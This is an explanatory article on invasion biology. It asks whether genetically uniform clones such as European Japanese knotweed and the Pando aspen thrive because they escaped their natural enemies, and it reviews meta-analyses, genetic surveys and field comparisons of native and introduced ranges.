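# Successful clones and enemy release: when genetic uniformity is safe

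## Why uniformity is thought dangerous, and what enemy release means

Enemy release is an idea from invasion biology, the study of how species spread after people carry them to new places. According to this idea, a species often does better in a new region because the parasites, diseases and plant-eating animals that limited it at home did not come with it. Biologists also use the idea to explain why some clones have spread across whole countries and some have lasted for centuries. Their success is puzzling because a clone has almost no genetic variety, and farmers and evolutionary theorists have long thought that such uniformity makes epidemics more likely.

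### Some terms

A clone is a set of individuals that descend from one ancestor without sex and so share its genes, apart from new mutations. The potatoes of a single variety are a clone because growers plant pieces of tuber instead of seed, so every plant in the field has the same genotype (set of genetic variants) as the plant the breeder first selected.

Botanists call everything that has grown from one seed a genet, and each stem or plant belonging to it a ramet. When a strawberry plant sends out runners that take root, each rooted plantlet is a ramet, and the parent and all its plantlets together make up one genet. A hillside of aspen trunks may also be a single genet, as Pando in Utah is. In disease, the number of ramets determines how much food is available to an enemy, while the number of genets determines how many different defences it has to overcome.

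Some plants also copy themselves through seed. In apomixis, the mother plant makes seed without fertilisation, so the offspring have her genotype. Many dandelions reproduce this way.

An organism's natural enemies are the parasites, pathogens, herbivores and predators that harm it. An adapted enemy is one that can exploit a particular host species or genotype well. Specialist enemies attack one host or a few related ones, while generalists attack many.

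### The argument that uniformity is fatal

Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, trace the worry about uniform crops to a 1767 treatise on the rusts and smuts of wheat. In 1949 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane extended the idea to wild populations, suggesting that disease helps keep them varied. Biologists now use the term "monoculture effect" to mean that parasites do better in genetically uniform host populations.

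Enemies can often infect some genotypes of a host and not others. The members of a clone share a genotype, so an enemy that can infect one of them can infect them all. An enemy suited to a common genotype also finds more hosts, and so leaves more descendants, than one suited to a rare genotype. Natural selection therefore favours enemies that can infect common genotypes, and the genotype of a large clone is very common. By this argument, some enemy should eventually become able to infect the clone, and the whole clone should succumb.

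How well genetic diversity protects a host population depends heavily on how specific infection is. Paplauskas (2026), in *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*, contrasts two schemes that biologists use. Under "matching alleles", a parasite genotype infects only hosts whose genetic variants correspond to its own, so a mixed host population contains many hosts that any one parasite strain cannot infect. Under "gene-for-gene" infection, some parasite genotypes can infect many or all host genotypes, so mixing the hosts gives little protection. Real pairs of host and parasite lie somewhere between these extremes, and for most of them nobody has worked out where.

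Sharing a genotype can also protect a clone, because a strain that cannot infect one member cannot infect the others. Paplauskas therefore expects the outcome to depend on how varied the parasites are. When a uniform population meets a single strain, either nearly every host is susceptible or nearly every host is resistant. Each additional strain raises the chance that one can infect the clone. When the parasites are varied, some strain probably will, and infection should be high in almost every population.

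Evidence from nature supports the claim that enemies target common genotypes. Gibson and Nguyen cite studies of a wild plant and its pathogen, and of freshwater snails and their parasites, in which parasites disproportionately attacked common host lineages. Biologists call the result negative frequency-dependent selection, meaning that a genotype does worse as it becomes more common. This is the core of the Red Queen hypothesis, which holds that sex persists because parents benefit from having offspring that differ from the genotypes local parasites have adapted to.

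For a clone to collapse, its enemies must also be present, have enough time and variation to adapt, and do enough harm to destroy the clone rather than just thin it out.

### What experiments on host diversity found

The strongest general support comes from two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. *Host genetic diversity limits parasite success beyond agricultural systems* (Ekroth, Rafaluk-Mohr and King, 2019) combined 67 comparisons from 23 studies outside farming and found that parasites did worse in genetically diverse host populations. Gibson and Nguyen combined 2,004 comparisons from 102 studies, covering 81 pairings of host and parasite. In experiments on crops, diversity cut parasitism by about half. In experiments on other hosts, mostly invertebrates, it cut parasitism by about 20%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with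 the data) of roughly 1% to 31%. In one rice trial they describe, growers who mixed varieties halved the damage from rice blast, a fungal disease, and no longer needed fungicide.

These are good reasons to believe that uniformity raises the risk of disease, but weaker evidence that it makes populations collapse. Gibson and Nguyen looked at how many hosts caught a parasite, how heavily it infected them and how many it killed, but not at whether populations survived in the long run. They also regard the crop figure as a best case. In 54 of the 55 crop studies, the researchers already knew which varieties resisted the disease, so genetic variety in the field was also variety in resistance. In 22 of the 25 studies on other hosts, the researchers put their mixtures together without that knowledge. Only three of those 25 studies concerned plants, and none of the three reported a large protective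 effect. This weakens the case for applying the wheat results to wild clonal plants, though three studies are too few to show that wild plants differ.

Across 22 studies of natural populations, by contrast, the average correlation between genetic diversity and parasitism was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. That average includes strong correlations in both directions. Gibson and Nguyen favour an explanation that the biologist Shawn Meagher proposed after studying worms in deer mice on islands in Michigan. Where chance determines a population's diversity, as when a few animals colonise an island, uniform populations should carry more parasites. Where hosts evolve in response to their parasites, heavy parasitism can keep a population diverse, so the most diverse populations may be the most infected. The island surveys fit the first prediction, with a correlation of −0.46. Surveys of threatened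 species did too, at −0.54, but the data included only three such species.

A wild clone that looks healthy and is lightly infected may be genetically uniform because parasites are scarce where it lives and nothing has selected for variety. Its good health would then reflect its location and be very weak evidence of how it would fare against a serious enemy.

The protection that diversity gives may also depend on how many host species the parasite can infect. Ekroth and colleagues concluded that it did not, but Paplauskas found a difference after pooling the data behind both meta-analyses and excluding plants, which left 211 comparisons from 48 studies. Host diversity clearly reduced the success of parasites restricted to one host species, by 0.54 standard deviations where the parasites were genetically uniform and by 0.76 where they were genetically diverse. For parasites with several host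 species, the estimated reductions were smaller, at 0.42 and 0.23, and neither differed clearly from zero. The difference between specialists and generalists was statistically significant.

I wouldn't read too much into the split by parasite variety, however, because 88 of the 89 comparisons with uniform parasites came from laboratories and most of the others came from the field.

Among asexual hosts, Paplauskas found that diversity made the outcome of infection less variable, which is closer to the idea of uniformity as a single bet. Its effect on the average outcome was too uncertain to determine.

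### From Elton to a definition of enemy release

None of this work tests whether the enemies are present, because in an experiment the researcher supplies the parasite. A plant shipped across an ocean may never meet the enemies it evolved with. Heger, Jeschke and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Description*, found a forerunner of this idea in a 1915 work by the Swiss botanist Albert Thellung, who attributed the rapid spread of newly arrived plants to the absence of their usual competitors and, often, of certain enemies.

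The classic book on the subject is *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants* (1958), by the Oxford ecologist Charles Elton. One of his examples was the eucalyptus, an Australian tree. California's eucalypts had come as seed, and when Elton wrote, leaf-eating insects left them alone. New Zealand and South Africa had imported young trees with Australian insects on them, and their plantations suffered badly. Daniel Simberloff and Anthony Ricciardi, who annotated the 2020 edition, add that many of the Australian pests turned up in California too from 1983 onwards. The three places differ in much besides insects, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it does show that the way a species happens to be transported can determine which enemies it meets, and that its escape from the others may be temporary.

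Most later researchers cite the definition from Keane and Crawley (2002), in *Exotic plant invasions and the enemy release hypothesis*. They proposed that plants introduced to a new region experience less regulation by herbivores and other natural enemies, and become more abundant and widespread as a result. Regulation here means keeping the population down, which requires more than eating some leaves.

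Other ecologists later extended the hypothesis to animals and loosened its wording, and one popular version referred to the "absence" of enemies. Heger and colleagues object that enemies are rarely completely absent. Their own version reads: "A reduced pressure by enemies in the non-native range contributes to invasion success." They use "pressure" to mean the combination of the number of enemy species, the number of individual enemies and the harm each does.

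For release to explain the success of a species, four things have to be true:

- Enemies limited the population in its native range, where it evolved or arrived unaided.
- The species left those enemies behind when people moved it.
- The enemies it met in the introduced range do less harm than the old ones did.
- The population grows or spreads more because of the difference.

Field workers can check the middle two by counting insects, scoring damaged leaves and comparing the two ranges. These methods can show enemy loss, which means fewer enemies or less damage from them. Enemy release is enemy loss that makes the population grow or spread more than it otherwise would, and counting enemies alone cannot establish that.

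A simple formula shows why. Let M be the average abundance of an enemy species and V the harm that each unit of it does to the growth of the host population. Release, R, is then the total harm at home minus the total harm abroad:

R = Σ(M × V) in the native range − Σ(M × V) in the introduced range

Suppose a plant has two enemies at home, an abundant mite that does no measurable harm and a scarce beetle that kills the roots. Leaving either one behind halves the plant's list of enemies, but R stays at zero if it loses the mite and may be large if it loses the beetle. Even a real fall in damage can fail to make the plant more abundant, because setting twice as much seed adds no plants if seedlings already fill every open space.

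*A mechanistic framework of enemy release* (Brian and Catford, 2023) treats the effect of release as the product of enemy impact, enemy diversity and host adaptation, so if any one of these is near zero, the effect is small. Host adaptation is especially relevant to clones. A sexual population that has escaped its enemies may evolve to put less into defence and more into growth, but a clone can adapt only through new mutations.

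Ecologists have often used enemy loss as a proxy for enemy release. Colautti and colleagues (2004) argued against any simple link between the two, because introduced species generally lose enemies. If both successful and unsuccessful arrivals lose enemies, the loss cannot by itself explain why some succeed. Brian (2024), in *Joshua Brian explores the link between plant damage and performance*, still found surprisingly few studies that tested the link between release and performance under natural conditions. Biological control is the deliberate release of a natural enemy to suppress a pest or weed, and an imported insect sometimes controls a rampant weed. Keane and Crawley noted that such successes do not directly test the enemy release hypothesis. An insect freed from its own parasites may damage the weed more than it did in its native range.

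### Two readings of a thriving clone

Ecologists define enemy release in terms of species, without reference to genetic variety, whereas the argument against uniformity concerns genotypes. Specialist enemies connect the two ideas. Paplauskas found diversity most useful against specialist parasites, and specialists are also the enemies a transported species is most likely to leave behind, since generalists are more likely to have relatives or equivalents in the new range. A clone that has escaped its specialists may therefore have escaped the enemies that make uniformity dangerous. This inference still needs testing in plants, which Paplauskas left out.

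If genetic uniformity is dangerous, clones should be young, rare or visibly in decline. Widespread old clones that are not visibly declining, such as Japanese knotweed in Europe, therefore look like counterevidence. There are two explanations to test. Uniformity may be harmless, at least for some kinds of organism, or it may be harmless only while adapted enemies are absent, in which case the argument against uniformity does not apply to these clones.

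A clone may be healthy in an introduced range because uniformity is harmless or because the enemies adapted to it are absent. These explanations predict different outcomes when such enemies are present. If uniformity is harmless, a clone should cope with the enemies in its native range, and an old enemy that arrives abroad should hurt it no more than it would hurt a genetically varied population of the same species. If a clone's safety depends on the absence of enemies, clones in the native range should suffer more than their sexual relatives, and clones abroad should be vulnerable once an enemy adapted to them arrives.

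*When the novelty wears off* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which enemy release lasted for as little as 50 years, because introduced plants gradually acquired enemies, including some that had followed them from their native range. A clone that flourishes for much longer than that is harder to explain by the absence of enemies alone, unless its particular enemies are unusually slow to spread.

All such comparisons are biased because biologists study the clones that have survived. A clone that an enemy wiped out two hundred years ago, before anyone recorded it, has left no ramets to count, so a list of thriving clones will always make uniformity look safer than it is.

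## Genetic surveys of widespread clones

Botanists often cannot tell by eye whether a stand of similar-looking plants is a single clone or the seedlings of many parents. Claims about thriving clones therefore depend on genetic surveys, in which researchers compare DNA from many stems. These surveys have confirmed that a few very successful populations are almost genetically uniform. In other cases, such as Japanese knotweed in North America, they have found more genetic variety than people generally assume.

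### How researchers recognise a clone

A genetic marker is a place in the genome that differs between individuals and that a laboratory can read cheaply. Researchers score each plant at several markers and treat the combined result as its fingerprint. With two older techniques, RAPD and AFLP, they copy many stretches of DNA at once and record which ones appear in each plant. Microsatellites are short repeated sequences whose length varies between individuals. In newer surveys, researchers read the DNA sequence directly and compare single letters at hundreds or thousands of sites, called SNPs.

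Two plants with the same fingerprint could be siblings that happened to inherit the same variants. If both parents carry variants A and a at some marker, a quarter of their offspring will be AA, half Aa and a quarter aa, so two siblings match at that marker with probability (1/4)² + (1/2)² + (1/4)² = 3/8. At ten such markers, inherited independently, the chance of a complete match is (3/8)¹⁰, or about 1 in 18,000. Markers at which both parents are AA don't help distinguish clones from siblings, because all the offspring match there.

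Heterozygous sites, where a plant has inherited different variants from its two parents, provide another test. When a plant fertilises itself, its offspring keep only half of these sites heterozygous on average, whereas a clone keeps all of them. *High genome heterozygosity revealed vegetative propagation over the sea in Moso bamboo* used this difference to trace bamboos from 15 regions of China, along with several Japanese lineages, to one original plant. *Uncovering the Nanozostera japonica species complex suggests cryptic speciation* used shared heterozygous sites to help sort 304 seagrass samples into 258 genets.

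Clone mates never look identical in sequence data, because mutations accumulate and sequencing machines make mistakes. Researchers therefore choose a threshold and count plants that differ by less than that as one clone. VanWallendael, Alvarez and Franks (2020) explain in *Patterns of population genomic diversity in the invasive Japanese knotweed species complex* that a common method is to plot the genetic distances between all pairs of samples and look for a peak near zero. *Propagation path of a flowering cherry (Cerasus × yedoensis) cultivar 'Somei-Yoshino'* reports 684 mutations across 46 trees of this clonal Japanese cherry, far less variation than separates one cherry variety from another. Because 71 of the mutations occurred in more than one tree, the researchers could sort the trees into eight groups and partly reconstruct how growers had spread the clone around the country.

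A clone also looks more uniform when researchers use fewer markers. *Harnessing clonal diversity in grapevine* describes a test of 15 selected lines of the Aglianico grape and 21 of Muscat of Alexandria, using a chip that reads about 18,000 sites in the genome. The chip detected only a few minor differences, but whole-genome sequencing later revealed extensive variation within grape varieties. Plants that match in a test may therefore still have differences it didn't detect. None of these methods directly measures disease resistance, the kind of variation that matters most to the argument against uniformity.

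### Japanese knotweed in Europe

Japanese knotweed is a tall East Asian perennial that spreads by rhizomes, or underground stems. Philipp Franz von Siebold, a Bavarian plant collector, introduced it to Leiden in the Netherlands. The plant won a gold medal from the Utrecht Society of Agriculture and Horticulture in 1847, according to Country Life's *Japanese knotweed*. The next year Siebold's catalogue offered 26 plants for 500 francs, the price of 250 of his hydrangeas.

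In August 1850 the botanic gardens at Kew, in London, received a consignment from Siebold that included a knotweed. The plant was male-sterile, meaning it was a female that made no working pollen. A nursery just outside London was selling it by 1854. Fennell and colleagues (2018), in *Japanese knotweed (Fallopia japonica)*, date the first record outside gardens to 1886, in South Wales, and note that British nurseries still sold the plant in 1990. A 0.7-gram piece of rhizome can grow into a new plant if it includes a node, so rivers and lorries carrying soil can spread knotweed without seed.

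Bailey, in a thesis that the University of Leicester put online in 2011, found only male-sterile plants of the common variety in the British Isles. Without pollen of their own kind, they set seed only when a related species pollinates them, and the seedlings are hybrids. This made a single clone plausible, but several different females would have reproduced the same way.

In *The use of molecular markers to study patterns of genotypic diversity*, Hollingsworth, Hollingsworth and colleagues (1998) found one knotweed genotype along the River Kelvin in Glasgow. In her thesis from the same year, *Clonal Growth and Hybridisation in Some Invasive Fallopia spp*, Michelle Hollingsworth used RAPDs to compare plants from across Britain and concluded that the entire population was probably one genet. All the samples she examined from continental Europe and North America had the same genotype.

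For the British result, most later researchers cite Hollingsworth and Bailey (2000), *Evidence for massive clonal growth in the invasive weed Fallopia japonica*, which also used RAPDs. The website Oddity Central describes what appears to be the same survey and says it covered 150 samples from across the United Kingdom. VanWallendael and colleagues quote a description of the British clone as "one of the world's largest vascular plants", though it consists of many separate pieces.

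RAPDs revealed no variation in Japanese knotweed, but they sample only a small part of the genome and could have missed some. In Hollingsworth's thesis, the same technique revealed several genotypes of giant knotweed, a close relative, and many genotypes of the hybrid between the two species, so it can detect variation in plants like these.

Later surveys elsewhere in Europe mostly agree. *A Survey of Genetic Variation and Genome Evolution* reports that fewer than 1% of markers varied in three of four Polish populations of Japanese and giant knotweed, and cites several studies that found Japanese knotweed to be uniform in other European countries. The largest comparison with the native range comes from Zhang, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2024), in *Biogeography of a Global Plant Invader*. They examined 265 plants from three continents at seven places in the DNA of the chloroplast, the part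 of the cell that carries out photosynthesis. They counted the distinct sequences, or haplotypes:

| Region | Plants | Chloroplast haplotypes |
|---|---|---|
| China | 110 | 26 |
| Japan | 51 | 12 |
| South Korea | 13 | 7 |
| North America | 30 | 2 |
| Europe | 61 | 1 |

The European haplotype also occurs in Japan, which fits the historical account of Siebold's import. Chloroplast DNA cannot prove that the European plants are one clone. Knotweed inherits its chloroplasts mainly from the mother, so different seedlings of one female would share a haplotype. The case for a single European clone rests on the RAPDs and other nuclear markers, together with the absence of males.

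### Why North American knotweed is more varied

Knotweed reached North America more than once. Zhang and colleagues think it was most likely introduced twice from Europe and once directly from Japan. Male plants also grow in North America, and females can produce tens of thousands of seeds a year.

In *Genetic diversity and clonal vs. sexual reproduction in Fallopia spp. (Polygonaceae)*, Grimsby, Tsirelson and colleagues (2007) took 66 stems at regular intervals from three stands in and around Boston and compared them at eight microsatellite markers. They found 26 genotypes. One, a female, grew in all three stands and matched the British clone. Each of the other 25 grew in only one stand.

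To measure how clonal each stand was, they used the index

D = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

where N is the total number of stems and n is the number belonging to a particular genotype. D is the probability that two stems picked at random have different genotypes. It is 0 if the whole stand is one clone and 1 if every stem is different. After adjusting for how densely the stems grew, Grimsby and colleagues obtained values of 0.58, 0.62 and 0.73. These stands clearly contained both clones and seedlings. The diversity was still modest, since two to four founding plants could have produced all the genotypes in any one stand.

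VanWallendael and colleagues sampled more widely, with 88 plants from 38 sites and 12,912 SNPs. The plants fell into three groups that probably correspond to Japanese knotweed, giant knotweed and their hybrid. Even within the Japanese group, most plants differed from each other by more than the team would expect of clone mates. The median genetic distance was 0.094, within the range that other researchers found among sexually reproducing tomatoes. The team rejected the idea that North American knotweed is entirely clonal.

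By contrast, two earlier AFLP studies cited by VanWallendael and colleagues found no variation in Japanese knotweed from the mid-Atlantic states or the Pacific Northwest. Hybrids, which are hard to recognise by eye, may explain some of the difference. Grimsby and colleagues could not clearly distinguish pure from hybrid plants in their stands, so an unknown share of their 26 genotypes may be hybrids.

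Japanese knotweed also has eight sets of chromosomes, and software written for species with two sets can mistake differences between copies within a plant for differences between plants. VanWallendael and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they restricted the analysis to 265 very reliable sites, and again when they used a method that does not assume two sets. This makes simple sequencing error an unlikely explanation. A more direct check would be to run plants known to belong to the British clone through the same procedure and measure how much genetic distance it reports between them.

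Europe is therefore the better place to study knotweed as a clone. The plant also thrives in North America, but sexual reproduction and hybridisation may contribute to its success there, so that success is weaker evidence that a genetically uniform population can be safe.

### Dandelions, crayfish and water hyacinth

The common dandelion shows why it matters whether "uniform" describes a lineage or a species. Most of the dandelions that people have spread around the world are triploid and have three sets of chromosomes, which do not divide evenly into eggs. They avoid this problem through apomixis, or asexual seed production. Each lineage is therefore a clone, and wind can carry its seeds a long way.

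Dandelions have many apomictic lineages. In parts of Europe, triploids grow among sexual dandelions with two sets of chromosomes. Pollen from a triploid sometimes fertilises a sexual plant, and some of the seedlings become new apomictic lineages. One field may therefore hold many clones, and a disease that can infect one may not be able to infect its neighbours. This makes a dandelion meadow more like a mixture of crop varieties than a field of one potato variety, so the success of dandelions as a species is poor evidence that uniform populations are safe. The history of a single widespread lineage would be more informative.

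Marbled crayfish come closer to the simple picture of a single clone spreading widely. They are all female, carry three sets of chromosomes and lay eggs that develop without fertilisation. They first drew attention in the German aquarium trade in the 1990s and now live wild in several countries, including Madagascar. VanWallendael and colleagues, citing a 2018 genome study by Gutekunst and others, treat them as a single genotype that has invaded ecosystems around the world. Their spread shows that a genetically uniform animal population can grow quickly, but the clone is only a few decades old, so it provides little evidence of how long such a population can last.

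Water hyacinth, a floating plant from South America, spreads clonally but, unlike the marbled crayfish, can also reproduce sexually where conditions allow seedlings to grow. A worldwide AFLP survey by Spencer Barrett's group at the University of Toronto found that about four-fifths of the introduced populations consisted of a single clone, and the same clone dominated most of them. Some introduced populations contained several genotypes, probably because seedlings had established there.

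### Pando

Pando, a native aspen clone in Utah, covers 42.6 hectares, has about 47,000 stems and may be extremely old. Its trunks live for about 110 years on average, and its spreading roots keep sending up replacements. In *Mosaic of somatic mutations in one of Earth's largest organisms, Pando*, Pineau, Mock and colleagues mapped the clone by collecting leaves on a 50-metre grid. Of 184 samples, 89 formed a distinct genetic cluster. Its edges matched the boundaries that earlier researchers had drawn using microsatellites and the trees' appearance.

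The researchers then looked for somatic mutations, which are DNA changes that arise during growth and were absent from the original seed. They discarded variants also found in neighbouring clones or in 100 aspens from elsewhere in the region, since Pando had probably inherited those. They also discarded variants found in only one sample, as likely errors, and those found in more than 80% of samples, as likely inherited. This left 3,942 putative somatic mutations in the 89 stems.

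Mutations can be used to estimate a clone's age. If stems have accumulated d mutations per base of DNA since their common ancestor, and mutations arise at a rate of μ per base per year, the clone is roughly d/μ years old. Pineau and colleagues used a more elaborate family-tree model, but it follows the same logic, so doubling the assumed mutation rate still halves the estimated age.

They also had to estimate how many mutations they had missed or wrongly included. When they sequenced 12 samples eight more times each, they found that the original sequencing had caught only about 20% of the mutations in the repeats. The estimated age was about 36,000 years if the survey had missed about 80% of the real mutations, about 17,000 if only about 20% of those it detected were real, and about 34,000 if it had made neither error. A second set of samples, from two small areas, widened the range to 12,000–37,000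 years. An earlier draft, *Mosaic of Somatic Mutations in Earth's Oldest Living Organism, Pando* (2024), had put the age at 16,000–80,000 years.

In its published assessment, the journal *eLife* called the study "useful" but judged the evidence for several main conclusions, including the age, to be "incomplete". Both reviewers thought the sequencing was too shallow. Pando is triploid, and a new mutation affects only one of its three chromosome copies, so it should appear in about a third of the DNA fragments read at that site. The study accepted samples averaging as few as four reads per site. With four reads, the chance of missing the mutation is (2/3)⁴, or about 20%, even if every cell in the leaf carries it. Many mutations are present in only some cells, which makes them even harder to detect.

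One reviewer also objected that the mutation rate came from another tree species, and doubted that any reanalysis could make the dates reliable. The same reviewer was troubled that stems growing close together did not share more mutations than distant ones, as they should. Across the whole clone, the correlation between distance and shared mutations was only −0.02. Pineau and colleagues suggest that roots may have mixed the lineages over thousands of years, or that many mutations never pass from one stem to the next. The reviewer thought many false positives were a more likely explanation. Leaves within the two small areas showed a clearer pattern, with a correlation of −0.44, which would be surprising if all the mutations were random errors.

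Pollen in a nearby lake shows that aspens or their relatives have grown in the area continuously for at least 15,000 years. This is consistent with a very old clone, but pollen cannot show whether the trees belonged to the same clone.

Pando's size gives a cruder estimate of its age that does not depend on mutations. Aspen roots extend up to 15 metres per generation of stems, and the clone is about two kilometres across at its widest. Even if it began in the middle and each generation took only 20 years, it would have needed more than 1,300 years to grow this large. Pando is almost certainly a single clone that has survived for many centuries among the natural enemies of its native range. It is uncertain whether it is older than the end of the last ice age.

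### Do somatic mutations make a clone less uniform?

Clones that accumulate enough useful differences may escape the dangers of uniformity even if their enemies remain. The obvious source of these differences is somatic mutation. At the rate Pineau and colleagues assumed, a plant with three copies of a 500-million-base genome would gain about one mutation every five years along each line of growth, or more than 9,000 a year across a clone of 47,000 stems.

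Very few of these mutations are likely to help against an enemy. Most fall in DNA where they have little effect, and each starts in a single cell. *Somatic Evolution of Stem Cell Mutations in Long-Lived Plants* describes how mutations can take over large parts of a plant through the chance replacement of stem cells as it branches, so a mutation can spread without being useful. A mutation that works only when every chromosome copy carries it will usually have no effect in Pando, which has three sets of chromosomes, or in knotweed, which has eight. If one stem acquires partial resistance to a fungus and another acquires resistance to a beetle, the clone cannot combine the two through sex.

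Grapevines show that somatic mutations can still produce valuable traits. Growers have long built up distinct lines within a variety by picking out unusual vines and taking cuttings from the best. A wild clone relies instead on natural selection among its stems, which is slow if stems live for a century and an improved one has little room to spread.

Somatic mutation therefore leaves a large, old clone not quite uniform, but no survey described here found that it had produced a mix of resistant and susceptible stems. Mutation is even less likely to have done so in a clone as young as European knotweed.

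### Epigenetic variation

Epigenetic changes alter how a cell uses its genes without changing the DNA sequence. The best-studied change is methylation, in which small chemical tags attach to the DNA. Some tags respond to the environment and others change at random. Cells often copy the tags when they divide, so a cutting can inherit them from its parent plant.

DNA methylation can change much faster than DNA sequence. *An epigenetic toolbox for conservation biologists* gives rates of about 1 in 10,000 per site per generation for methylation and 1 in a billion for sequence, and suggests that this difference may help clonal species cope with varied environments. Clonal plants are convenient for studying this idea because genetic differences do not confuse the comparison.

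The most thorough test comes from alligator weed, a South American plant that spreads in China entirely by fragments. For *Transient Stability of Epigenetic Population Differentiation in a Clonal Invader*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2019) collected 60 plants from six places with different climates. Only six of 469 AFLP markers varied, and 44 of the plants had the same genotype. Methylation varied far more, and 89% of that variation was between populations, so plants from one place tended to share a pattern.

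Shi and colleagues then grew the plants together and repeatedly restarted them from stem cuttings. The methylation differences between populations faded gradually, whereas direct responses to local conditions should have disappeared quickly and permanent differences should have remained. After ten asexual generations, 38% of the methylation sites were unchanged and the populations were still distinguishable. Methylation diversity within populations fell sharply only after the researchers moved the plants from an outdoor garden to a growth chamber for the later generations. The chamber's constant conditions may therefore have erased some differences that would have lasted longer outdoors.

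This is good evidence that clonal plants can retain traces of past environments for several generations. The experiment tracked methylation but did not test growth, survival or resistance to enemies, so it does not show whether the traces help the plants. Work on other clones has the same gap. *Variability in DNA Methylation and Generational Plasticity in the Lombardy Poplar* examined a single tree genotype that people have planted around the world since the eighteenth century. About two-thirds of the methylation sites varied among cuttings grown in a shared greenhouse, but only 7.8% of the variation corresponded to the country the cuttings came from.

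Richards, Schrey and Pigliucci (2012), in *Invasion of diverse habitats by few Japanese knotweed genotypes*, compared knotweed populations from marshes, beaches and roadsides in the United States. A later review, *Epigenetic Mechanisms of Plant Adaptation to Biotic and Abiotic Stresses*, reports that the study covered 16 populations of Japanese knotweed and its relatives, and that only four of about 200 markers varied. Differences in methylation matched differences in habitat better than differences in DNA sequence did. That could mean that epigenetic changes adapted the plants to each habitat, or only that salt and flooding alter methylation in marsh plants. Robertson and colleagues returned to the question in 2020 and acknowledged that the function of the differences was still unknown.

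*Hybridization increases invasive knotweed success* found that knotweeds from different European sites varied in how well they regenerated and grew, despite having no known genetic differences. Irimia, Parepa and colleagues (2026), in *Phenotypic plasticity of invasive knotweed across Europe*, found little sign that such variation suits plants to their local surroundings. They grew plants from 46 European populations in three gardens, at the southern edge, centre and northern edge of the plant's European range. Plants from near a garden or from a similar climate did not perform better there than the others. All the plants adjusted their growth strongly to the garden they were in, which suggests that one flexible genotype can manage across much of Europe without locally adapted versions. However, populations from further north adjusted some traits more than southern ones.

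Epigenetic changes would have more difficulty protecting a clone from disease than from climate, because they cannot supply a resistance gene that the clone has never had. They might turn its existing defences up or down, and an epidemic could spread more slowly among stems that differed in this way. None of these studies tested for such protection, which would require exposing ramets with the same genotype but different methylation to the same enemy and checking whether any difference in resistance persisted in their cuttings.

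### Why one clone spread and others did not

Genetic surveys can identify which clone spread but are much less able to explain why it succeeded. Siebold's knotweed may have had an unusually good genotype, or it may have benefited from leaving its enemies in Asia. Nurseries also helped spread it for more than a century. It had hardly any rival genotypes in Europe, so its dominance there does not show that it was better than other knotweeds.

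Massachusetts offers a slightly better comparison, because the British clone grows there alongside others and was the only genotype found in all three stands that Grimsby and colleagues sampled. This evidence is still ambiguous, because many of the other genotypes may be recent seedlings that have had no time to spread, whereas gardeners had probably planted the British clone in many places. Water hyacinth's dominant clone is hard to interpret for the same reason. It may be unusually hardy, or it may be the one that people happened to carry abroad.

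Failed clones usually leave nothing to sample, but there is a rare record of one in knotweed. The Garden History Blog's *More than just a knotty problem…* (2018) describes a live specimen at Chiswick, in west London, that was earlier than Siebold's and that drawings suggest was a Chinese strain. It grew poorly, flowered once in 20 years, and was probably never propagated. A genetic survey of British knotweed today would find Siebold's plant everywhere and no trace of the Chiswick one. The Chiswick plant is known only from gardeners' records and drawings, and nobody knows how many other introduced clones died out unrecorded.

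## Surveys of enemies in native and introduced ranges

If introduced clones thrive because they left their enemies behind, they should suffer less from insects and diseases abroad than the same species does at home. Ecologists have surveyed Japanese knotweed and other introduced species in both ranges, and most of them, including knotweed, suffer much less abroad. It is much harder to tell from these surveys whether the species spread because they escaped their enemies.

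### Knotweed at home and abroad

Irimia, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Continental Shifts of Ecological Strategy in a Global Plant Invader*, surveyed 150 populations of knotweed, 50 each in China, Europe and the United States. On each continent they followed a route of about 2,000 kilometres, stopping roughly every 40. At each stop they chose five stems at regular intervals and took five leaves from each. They recorded how much of the leaf area herbivores had eaten and whether the plant showed signs of disease. They estimated biomass by multiplying the average volume of a stem by the number of stems per square metre.

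| | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf area lost to herbivores | baseline | 79% lower | 76% lower |
| Plants with pathogen lesions | 91% | 14% | 17% |
| Standing biomass | baseline | 474% higher | 300% higher |
| Leaf toughness | baseline | 24% lower | 9% lower |
| Leaf lignin (woody fibre) | baseline | 23% lower | 65% lower |

European knotweed stands had nearly six times the biomass of Chinese stands, and American stands had four times as much as Chinese stands. Leaves in the introduced ranges were also softer, less woody and richer in nitrogen relative to carbon, which usually makes leaves better food, so toughness cannot explain why so few insects ate them. American plants contained more alkaloids, a group of bitter or toxic compounds, but European plants did not, and herbivores left both largely alone. Irimia and colleagues add that nobody has found specialist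 herbivores established on knotweed in its introduced ranges.

European knotweed is probably a single genotype and American knotweed is more varied, yet the European plants were slightly healthier. This is the opposite of what we would expect if uniformity alone increased disease. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two continents differ in climate and many other ways. Both also have so few knotweed enemies that uniformity may have done little harm there.

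Some of the plants were hybrids with giant knotweed. In Europe, five populations consisted of hybrids and one was mixed, while in the United States 12 consisted of hybrids and six were mixed. But within each range the hybrids differed little from the pure species, so they are unlikely to account for gaps this large.

Using China as the baseline is a bigger problem. Siebold's plant came from Japan, and the Chinese populations are not closely related to those in Europe and America. *Cross-continental variation of herbivore resistance in a global plant invader* describes two common gardens, where researchers grew plants of different origins side by side. The introduced plants differed in herbivore resistance from Chinese plants but not from Japanese plants. Part of the gap in leaf damage may therefore reflect a difference between Chinese and Japanese knotweed that existed before anyone shipped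 the plant abroad.

The Chinese sites were also warmer, shadier and wetter in summer, and had poorer soil. The team visited Europe and the United States in late May and June 2019 but China in July and August 2020, so the Chinese leaves had probably had longer to collect holes and lesions. Each visit captured only one point in time, and Europe was in drought in 2019. These differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 14% and 91%, but they make its exact size unreliable.

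Maurel, Fujiyoshi and colleagues (2013), in *Biogeographic comparisons of herbivore attack, growth and impact of Japanese knotweed*, surveyed the plant in France and in Japan, the source of the introduced plants. French plants had far fewer plant-eating enemies, lost much less leaf, grew larger and crowded out other species more strongly. But the French plants all had eight sets of chromosomes, and the Japanese plants surveyed all had four. Extra chromosome sets can change a plant's size and chemistry, so Maurel and colleagues could not separate the effect of the chromosomes from the effect of the move to France.

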